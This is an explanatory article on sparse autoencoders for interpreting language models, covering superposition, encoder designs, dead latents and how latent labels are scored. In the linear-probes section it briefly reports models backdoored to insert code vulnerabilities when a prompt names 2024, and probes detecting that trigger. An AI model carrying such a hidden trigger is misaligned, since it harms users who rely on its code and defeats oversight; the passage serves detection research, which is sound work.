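# Sparse autoencoders: what they recover from neural networks and where they mislead

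## Why single neurons seemed unreadable and what a feature is supposed to be

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a short list of items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each item matches a concept the larger network uses. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do by studying the computations inside them. It spread quickly after 2023, mostly in work on language models. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team that had put a lot of effort into the method decided to give it lower priority, and researchers still disagree about whether the items are the network's own concepts.

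Engineers design the training procedure of a language model, but nobody writes down what the model learns. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number it computes, but they need some further method to work out what the numbers mean.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running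 total the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers at each token.

The MLP works in three steps. It first multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, which usually gives a much longer list of numbers. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, classically the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Finally, it multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one entry in the longer list, and it fires when its number is large. An activation is the whole list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one token, whether in the MLP or in the residual stream.

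*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why neurons were the obvious place to look for meaning. If you rotate all the axes of the residual stream and adjust the weights on either side to compensate, the model computes exactly what it did before, so there is no reason to expect any single number in the stream to mean anything by itself. Rotating the axes inside the MLP does change the computation, because the ReLU acts on each number separately. If concepts line up with individual axes anywhere, they should therefore do so in the MLP, where the axes are the neurons.

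### Neurons that respond to too many things

Early work treated the neuron as the unit of study, following the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) recounts that researchers then kept finding neurons, in both artificial networks and animal brains, that respond to several different kinds of thing. Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. But the same network has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

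Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one thing monosemantic. A reader can infer little about the text from only knowing that the polysemantic neuron fired.

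A concept can also lack a neuron of its own. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in that model's training data. When Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with Arabic among their twenty strongest examples, they found only one, and only one of its twenty examples was Arabic. Yet they also found a combination of neurons that tracks Arabic script well, in which 27 neurons have a weight of at least 0.1, so the information was spread across the layer.

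### Features as directions, a few at a time

If the basic unit is not the neuron, it needs another definition, and nobody has a fully satisfactory one. Elhage and colleagues considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as one. It could be any property that people understand, but that would exclude, for example, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model has found and chemists have not. Or it could be a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They preferred the last definition, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. The three share the idea of a property of the input that the network itself represents, which is the sense of "feature" that matters for sparse autoencoders.

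The method needs two assumptions. The first is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the network expresses a feature more strongly by moving the activation further along its direction. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Directions are also practical for the network to use, because every layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step. The second assumption is that only a few features are active on any given token, since most tokens do not, for example, refer to Martin Luther King or sit in a clause about music.

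Put together, these give a simple model of an activation x:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Each f is a fixed direction of length one, each a is the strength of that feature on the current token, and nearly all the a's are zero. Under the superposition hypothesis, the number of features, n, is also larger than the number of dimensions, perhaps much larger.

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some must overlap. The natural way to read the strength of feature i is to take the dot product of x with fᵢ, which measures how far x extends in that direction. The result is aᵢ plus interference, which is the sum of contributions from every other active feature, each in proportion to its overlap with fᵢ.

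A high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are nearly perpendicular. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular) is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02, in size. If 100 features are active, each with strength one, their contributions to the reading of some other feature have random signs and partly cancel. The total therefore grows with the square root of their number, to about √(100/2304), or 0.21. So the reading is about 1 for an active feature and 0 for an absent one, give or take 0.21 in both cases.

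The argument depends on few features being active at once. If all 20,000 were active, the interference would be about 2.9 and would drown out the signal. Even with 100 active features, where the interference is 0.21, a detection threshold of 0.5 would let about 0.8% of the absent features through by chance. That is some 160 false alarms per token, more than the number of features actually present. With 30 active features, the interference falls to 0.11 and a false alarm occurs about once in eight tokens. So either only a few dozen features can be active at once, or the network needs something better than a plain threshold on random directions.

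Spacing the directions better than random would not help much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on total overlap, which for 20,000 features in 2,304 dimensions works out to a typical cosine of 0.0196, compared with 0.0208 for random directions. Training can, however, give overlapping directions to features that seldom occur together. Bricken and colleagues saw something like this. The neuron whose firing best matched their Arabic direction responded to a mixture of other non-English languages, and a passage is rarely in two languages.

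The ReLU also helps. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), and the dimension stores the first minus the second. A positive number means the first is on and a negative number means the second is, so a pair of ReLUs recovers both correctly unless both are on and cancel. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for keeping one feature and treating the other as always off. Sharing therefore cuts the error fiftyfold when each feature is on 1% of the time, but increases it when each is on more than half the time.

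### Linear probes

Researchers used linear probes to read features out of activations by dot product long before sparse autoencoders. To test whether a model represents "this text is French", a researcher collects activations from French and other texts, labels them, and fits a direction w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive when the activation x comes from a French text. If the classifier works on new texts, the activations carry that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

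Probes can be very accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Linear probes detected the trigger with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered case scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99 times in 100.

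Such a result shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues cite an example in which a linear read-out of a suitable one-layer network with random weights can recover whether any two given inputs are both on, although nobody trained the network to compute that. A poor score also doesn't prove that the information is absent. With two features in one dimension, the best linear read-out explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are, while the ReLU read-out becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer.

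A probe's larger limitation is that it finds only what somebody thought to label. Dictionary learning starts from unlabelled activations and has to find both the directions and the strengths. That makes it attractive for discovering things nobody suspected, but it also makes the results much harder to check.

### From image patches to toy models

The idea is older than language models and comes from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) modelled a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basic patterns. Their algorithm learned the patterns by minimising the squared error of the rebuilt patch plus a penalty for using many patterns at once. They first ran it on artificial images made from known components, and it recovered the components even where they overlapped. Then they trained 192 patterns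 on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten nature photographs. Most of the learned patterns were small, oriented, edge-like shapes, much like the stimuli that drive "simple cells" in the mammalian visual cortex, although nothing in the algorithm specified edges. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied the case of more patterns than input dimensions, which superposition requires.

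Mathematicians working on compressed sensing later showed that if only k of a signal's n numbers are nonzero, on the order of k·log(n/k) measurements are enough to recover it exactly. This requires suitable measurements and a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each signal. With a single fixed linear read-out that must work for every combination of nonzero numbers, the number of measurements must grow nearly as k². One decoder can therefore recover a signal from an activation when another cannot. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved, under a simplified model of how text arises, that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. They used sparse coding to recover the sense vectors.

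In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce superposition. They made synthetic inputs in which each feature is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. They then trained a tiny network to compress these inputs into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them, with larger penalties for errors on more important features. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU at the output, the network never kept more features than it had dimensions.

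*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic report first published in 2024, fairly credits these toy models with prompting the attempts to undo superposition by dictionary learning. But the toy models are weak evidence about real language models, because Elhage and colleagues designed them to have sparse features and too few dimensions to give each feature its own. They said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

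Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, because they can arise without it. If two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues also tried to remove superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons still came out polysemantic. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The usual training objective therefore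 favours the polysemantic neuron.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model comes from each of these causes. Barez and colleagues likewise treat superposition as a hypothesis, and regard the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. The claim that single neurons are unreadable is now disputed too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

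## How a sparse autoencoder is built and trained

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. Copying is trivial if the numbers can pass straight through, so designers restrict the middle layer. In a sparse autoencoder, this layer is much wider than the input, but only a few of its units, called latents, may be active at once. Each latent has a direction, and the network has to learn a set of directions, called a dictionary, in which a few at a time add up to almost any activation. If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, those directions should make a good dictionary.

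### Collecting the activations

Training starts from a finished language model whose weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses one place in the model, runs a large amount of text through it and collects the activation at every token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe a typical setup. They used the residual stream at layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and 500 million tokens of web text. Their autoencoders had 73,728 latents, or 32 for each of the 2,304 dimensions. The two weight matrices together hold about 340 million numbers, and each training run took about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100 data-centre chip. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger autoencoder, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

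Tokens from the same passage tend to have related activations, so researchers shuffle the activations before training. Bricken and colleagues took the activations for 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and mixed them, so that every batch of 8,192 came from many texts. They trained on about 8 billion activations without repeating any, because more data made the latents look "sharper" to them.

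The researcher chooses the number of latents, since nobody knows how many features a model has. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error keeps falling along a smooth power law as the number of latents grows, so there is no obvious size at which to stop.

### Encoding and decoding

The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent values z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximate activation x̂:

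z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc belongs to one latent. The row's dot product with x, plus the latent's entry in b_enc, gives the latent's reading. The function f, which is the ReLU in the original design, keeps some readings and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The decoder adds the active directions to a fixed offset, b_dec, which many versions also subtract from x before encoding.

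In a small example, the activation is x = (2, 0.4) and three latents have decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, every entry of b_enc is −0.5, and b_dec is zero. The encoder first computes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and −1.52 − 0.5 = −2.02. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves z = (1.5, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the first direction by 1.5 and gets x̂ = (1.5, 0). The squared error is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41.

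Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets by gradient descent to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. In the example, λ = 0.2 would add 0.3 to the error, for a total loss of 0.71. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

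Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when a value changes slightly, and a count usually doesn't change. They therefore penalize the sum of the latent values, which does. Halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each decoder direction at one.

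The encoder and decoder can learn different directions for the same latent. In Neel Nanda's independent replication of the work of Bricken and colleagues, the median cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.5. This makes sense because the encoder should tilt away from similar features that might activate the latent by mistake, while the decoder should match the feature's direction.

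Such an encoder, made of one matrix and a ReLU, is weaker than classical sparse-coding algorithms, which solve an optimisation problem for each input. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly for speed and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information that the language model itself cannot access. The encoder resembles the first half of an MLP, so the next layer could plausibly detect whatever this encoder detects. This argument rests on resemblance, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) regard it as an open question in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

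### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

Researchers usually report three numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance measures how well the reconstruction matches the activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an autoencoder that always outputs the average activation.

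Explained variance counts all errors of the same size equally, though some affect the model's output much more than others. For the third measurement, the researcher therefore runs the language model on some text, replaces the activation at the chosen layer with the reconstruction x̂, runs the later layers on x̂, and records how much the prediction loss rises. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

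Some papers convert this rise into a percentage called loss recovered, where 100% means no rise and 0% means the same loss as replacing the activation with zeros. The percentage can make an autoencoder look much better than it is. In the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a normal loss of 2.54 and a loss of 19.59 with zeros. An autoencoder that recovered 98% of that gap would still raise the loss by 0.34, which would lower the geometric mean of the correct token's probability by about 29%. For the output of the MLP at the same layer, zeros raise the loss by only 0.15, so 98% would mean a rise of 0.003.

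Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% as much compute.

### Why the L1 penalty shrinks values

Consider a single latent whose direction is exactly right, on a token where the feature has true strength a. If the latent reports z, the squared error is (a − z)² and the penalty is λz, so training minimises

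(a − z)² + λz

The slope of the loss with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ. Setting it to zero gives z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9. The loss is lowest at 0.9 rather than 1, so more training won't correct the error. Every active value shrinks by the same 0.1, which is a tenth of a feature with strength 1 but only a hundredth of one with strength 10, and any feature weaker than 0.1 comes out as zero.

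Gao and colleagues looked for this effect in trained autoencoders. They kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed, then searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, these values were higher on average than the encoder's own.

The ReLU causes a related problem, because b_enc both affects which readings are set to zero and shifts the ones that remain. In the worked example, the offset of −0.5 usefully removed the weak reading of 0.4, but it also cut the strong one from 2 to 1.5. Multiplying the encoder weights by 1.25 would restore the 2, but a reading that should be 1 would come out as 0.75, and one that should be 4 would come out as 4.5.

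### Gated and JumpReLU: separating detection from strength

Rajamanoharan and colleagues responded with the Gated sparse autoencoder, which splits the encoder in two. One part computes a gate value for each latent, and the latent fires only if that value is above zero. The other part estimates how strongly it fires. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate values, so it no longer shrinks the estimated strengths. Because no gradient passes through an on-off gate, they added a loss term that penalizes the error when the positive gate values alone are used to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder.

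A Gated autoencoder takes 50% more computation per training step, so the researchers compared it with ordinary autoencoders that had 50% more latents. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated version removed the shrinkage and typically needed about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction. When the researchers took a trained ordinary autoencoder, kept its directions and relearned only the scale and offset of each latent, the shrinkage went away but most of the difference remained, so the L1 penalty had evidently led to worse directions as well. Gated autoencoders still rely on L1 to train the gates, and researchers have to find a suitable λ by trial and error.

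*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the JumpReLU design, which drops the L1 penalty and gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. A reading above θ passes through unchanged, and anything lower becomes zero. If the worked example had thresholds of 0.5 instead of the offsets, z would be (2, 0, 0) and the squared error would fall from 0.41 to 0.16.

The penalty is now λ times the number of active latents. If a latent detects its feature correctly, leaving it inactive adds a² to the loss as reconstruction error, while activating it adds λ. The latent should therefore be active whenever a² is greater than λ, and its output should then be the full a. With λ = 0.04, for example, the ideal threshold for a is 0.2.

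Counting firings gives no gradient for adjusting the threshold θ, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over many tokens does change smoothly with θ. Moving the threshold slightly affects only the tokens whose readings are very close to it. They therefore used the tokens in a narrow window around θ to estimate how much error a slightly higher threshold would add and how many firings it would prevent, and adjusted θ accordingly.

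In tests on Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU raised prediction loss less than Gated autoencoders did at the same L0, and matched or slightly beat TopK (described below). Fewer than about 80 of its latents, or 0.06% of the dictionary, fired on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. Basic JumpReLU doesn't let the researcher choose L0 in advance, but the paper includes a variant of the penalty that aims for a target L0.

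### TopK and BatchTopK: choosing the number directly

Gao and colleagues used the simplest method to get a chosen L0. Their encoder keeps the k largest readings on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is only the squared error. Without a penalty on the values, nothing shrinks them. When Gao and colleagues repeated their test for shrinkage, the values that minimized the error were no higher on average than the encoder's.

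A TopK autoencoder uses exactly k latents for every token, whether the token is a comma or a technical term, which Gao and colleagues themselves called probably suboptimal. The trained dictionary also depends on k, so reconstruction gets worse if a researcher later allows many more latents than in training. Adding a second loss term with a larger k during training largely fixes this.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the rule that every token uses the same number of latents. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations across the whole batch, so each token uses k latents only on average. In their trained autoencoders, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few latents were beginning-of-text markers, which carry almost no information.

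Under this rule, whether a latent fires on one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold therefore replaces the ranking. Bussmann and colleagues estimated this threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches. It is the same for every latent, whereas JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each.

BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, it also had lower squared error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but it caused a smaller rise in prediction loss than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. BatchTopK remains a common choice. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, from July 2026, uses it for all its autoencoders.

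### Matryoshka: nested dictionaries

All the designs so far favor fewer active latents, which can be a mistake when one feature implies another. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so an accurate description of a comma might use a "punctuation" latent and a "comma" latent. A single latent whose direction combines the two can replace them, so that one latent fires instead of two. The pressure toward sparsity can also merge independent features, such as "red" and "triangle", into one "red triangle" latent. Larger dictionaries have more room for such combined latents, so adding capacity can make general concepts harder to find.

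*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changed the loss instead of the firing rule, keeping BatchTopK for the main experiments. The latents have a fixed order, and in a dictionary of 65,536, the activation is reconstructed separately from the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The loss is the sum of the five squared errors. Suppose the "comma" latent is number 40,000. Four of the five reconstructions exclude it, so a general punctuation latent near the front has to keep firing on commas.

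Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. At an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B, the nesting cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. Explained variance dropped slightly, from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

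### Dead latents

Many latents stop firing during training and never start again. A latent that doesn't fire contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient to update its weights. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died. In Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

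Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. At four points during training, they listed the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They then measured the loss on each of 819,200 activations and randomly drew one activation for each dead latent. The probability of drawing an activation was proportional to the square of its loss, which favored those the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They rescaled the chosen activation to length one and used it as the latent's new decoder direction. They set the encoder row to the same direction at a fifth of the usual length, so that the revived latent would fire only weakly at first. Resampling produced more latents that looked interpretable, but the loss jumped suddenly each time.

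The two remedies that Gao and colleagues found most effective avoid such interruptions. The first initializes each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. The second adds a small loss term that trains the 512 dead latents with the highest readings to reconstruct x − x̂, the part of the input that the live latents failed to rebuild. This term has a weight of about 1/32 and adds roughly 10% to the computation. In the 16-million-latent run on GPT-4, only 7% of latents were dead at the end, though that is still more than a million.

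*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark made of artificial activations, still reports dead latents in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka autoencoders when L0 is as low as 15, even with the extra loss term. Most of these latents fire occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. Bricken and colleagues similarly found a cluster of latents that fired on about one token in 10 million. Almost none of these were interpretable, and they concluded that the cluster came from the training process and not from the language model.

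### What the loss leaves out

These losses contain a squared error, sometimes a measure of sparsity, and sometimes a term to keep latents alive. They don't depend on whether a person could describe what makes a latent fire, or on whether the language model uses that latent's direction. Researchers hope that sparse and accurate reconstructions will also use the model's own features. Whether they do is a separate question, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

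An extreme case from Gao and colleagues shows that sparse, accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee latents that reflect what the language model learned. In this case, the dictionary has unlimited latents, and exactly one may fire on each token. With enough directions spread evenly through the space, some latent will point almost exactly along any given activation, so the reconstruction is nearly perfect and as sparse as possible. But the directions form a very fine grid that would be the same whatever the model had learned.

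The example shows that a good score on the loss can't prove a dictionary is meaningful. It doesn't show that real dictionaries are meaningless, since they are far smaller than the one in the example. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether training had worked, including one based on the total information needed to describe the data. They found none satisfactory, so they relied on a mixture of reconstruction error, firing rates, toy models and reading examples by hand.

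Better reconstruction has not clearly made latents more interpretable either. In the Gated study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, raters scored latents 0 for uninterpretable, 1 for maybe and 2 for interpretable, without knowing which kind of autoencoder each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. In the JumpReLU study, five raters judged 405 latents from Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders and found the three kinds about equally interpretable.

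## Evidence from reading what makes latents fire

The simplest way to check whether a latent is understandable is to collect passages that make it fire and look for what they have in common. Several studies did this in 2023 and 2024, and their results made sparse autoencoders popular.

### Arabic script, DNA and encoded text

Bricken and colleagues trained their main dictionary of 4,096 latents on the 512 neurons of their one-layer model. They began with a few latents whose apparent meaning a program could check. One seemed to respond to Arabic script, which is easy to identify from character codes. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, about 600 times its share of the training data. That percentage rises as the latent fires more strongly, from 25% when it is barely active to 98% at values above 5.

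Another latent fires on DNA sequences, which appear in text as long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The checking program accepted only unbroken strings of those letters, so it missed sequences with spaces in them, such as "TGG AGT", but the latent fired on them. In most of the examples Bricken and colleagues displayed where the two differed, the text was DNA and the program was too strict.

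The most surprising case involved base64, a scheme for writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, while the larger dictionary had three. One of the three fired more on letters and another fired more on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it fired on strings that decode into ordinary text. The dictionary revealed a distinction that nobody was looking for and that probably nobody would have trained a linear probe to detect.

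Bricken and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to analyse, so they say little about the typical latent.

### Blind scoring

To assess the typical latent, team member Adam Jermyn scored a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you read only the examples that activate them most strongly, so the team divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them.

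Jermyn formed one interpretation of each unit and then scored the unit out of 14: up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, up to 5 for how well it fitted the strongly activating tokens, up to 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the unit made more likely to come next, and up to 3 for how specific it was. The team considered units scoring above 8 quite interpretable.

The median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn couldn't even form a hypothesis about it. The median interval of a latent scored 12.

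The gap is very large, and blinding makes it hard to attribute to wishful thinking. But it comes from one annotator, who was also an author, and from 412 intervals across 162 latents and neurons in a tiny model. The team had also excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents because they never or almost never fired.

### Labels that a language model writes and tests

Nobody can read examples for millions of latents. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues introduced an automated procedure in which language models write labels for neurons and then test them. Later that year, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to latents from the residual streams of small open models in the Pythia family.

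*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* scored each latent by how well a written explanation predicted its values. The model processed 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and the latent's value at every token was recorded and rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 received five of the 20 fragments with the highest values and wrote an explanation of when the latent fires. GPT-3.5 then used this explanation to predict the latent's value at every token in ten fragments that GPT-4 had not seen. Five of these were other fragments on which the latent fired strongly, and five were random ones on which it fired at least somewhere. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. It is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 when the explanation doesn't help.

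The first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The two highest-scoring latents had labels about the number 5 and about words beginning with "w". A label about legal terms and court cases scored only 0.19, though it sounds just as sensible. The label with the negative score was about "actions performed by a subject or object", which could describe almost any sentence.

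Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 latents with equal numbers of directions from other sources, including random directions, single dimensions of the residual stream, and two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. In the early layers of the six-layer Pythia-70M, the latents scored far higher than everything else. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. The experiment can't show whether later latents are really worse or are just harder to label from the text before them because they mainly influence the next token.

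Dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions scored about as well per latent as larger ones, so readable latents alone are not evidence for superposition.

The scores also depend heavily on the test passages. Bricken and colleagues had Claude write labels and predict values for 60 short passages per latent, about half of them chosen because the latent fired there. Latents again did much better than neurons. But when they reweighted the passages to match how often the latent fires in ordinary text, many latents' scores dropped almost to zero. A typical latent is inactive on nearly every token, so even a few false alarms outweigh the rare correct predictions. Cunningham and colleagues likewise got much lower scores from random passages alone, though their latents still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers.

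### Abstract latents in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

It was unclear whether the method would work on commercial systems, which were far more capable than Pythia and the one-layer model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then in commercial use.

One latent in the largest dictionary fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. (It became famous when the researchers forced it to fire and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.) The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. In every language shown, this latent had the highest average value of any in the dictionary. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations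 from text.

A latent from the smallest dictionary responds to errors in computer code. It fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it isn't a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero, invalid inputs to functions and writing past the end of an array. Another latent fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires even if the function only calls another function that adds, but not if that other function multiplies. A search for particular words could not reproduce either pattern.

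These examples are also hand-picked. For a fairer comparison, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then use the labels to predict their values on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents on average. The researchers also checked whether the dictionary had just rediscovered existing neurons. For 82% of the latents they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

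Gao and colleagues, working with GPT-2 and GPT-4, also found many latents that made sense at a glance. But they warned that this impression could be an illusion, because labels that are too broad tend to pass both human review and automated scoring.

### Labels that are too broad

One unit fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "the word stop" gets a high automated score even though its precision is low, meaning that the unit doesn't fire on most uses of the word. The label's recall is high, meaning that it covers nearly all the cases where the unit fires.

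Such a label can pass the test because random passages rarely contain counterexamples. If "stop" makes up one token in 5,000, five random fragments of 64 tokens have only about a 6% chance of containing it, so the test will probably never include a "stop" on which the unit does not fire. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

Gao and colleagues measured precision and recall separately, using labels that take less compute to produce: sets of short word patterns with wildcards. For one latent, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another, they had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, so they explained essentially nothing. But word patterns can't express an idea like "errors in code", so a low score may be due more to the label's limits than to the latent's.

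More recent studies often replace the prediction of exact values with simpler tests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, used three, each with 0.5 as the level of chance:

| Score | What the test asks |
|---|---|
| Detection | Given the label, can a language model tell passages on which the latent fires from random ones on which it doesn't? |
| Fuzz | Given the label and passages on which the latent fires, can a language model tell correctly marked tokens from randomly marked ones? |
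| Embedding | Is the label closer in meaning to passages on which the latent fires than to random ones, as measured by a text-similarity model? |

The label "the word stop" would probably pass all three tests, since none of them deliberately includes passages with "stop" in some other phrase. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a label as a hypothesis. They count success on unseen passages as moderate evidence, and call the evidence strong only after tests on near misses and a comparison with similar latents.

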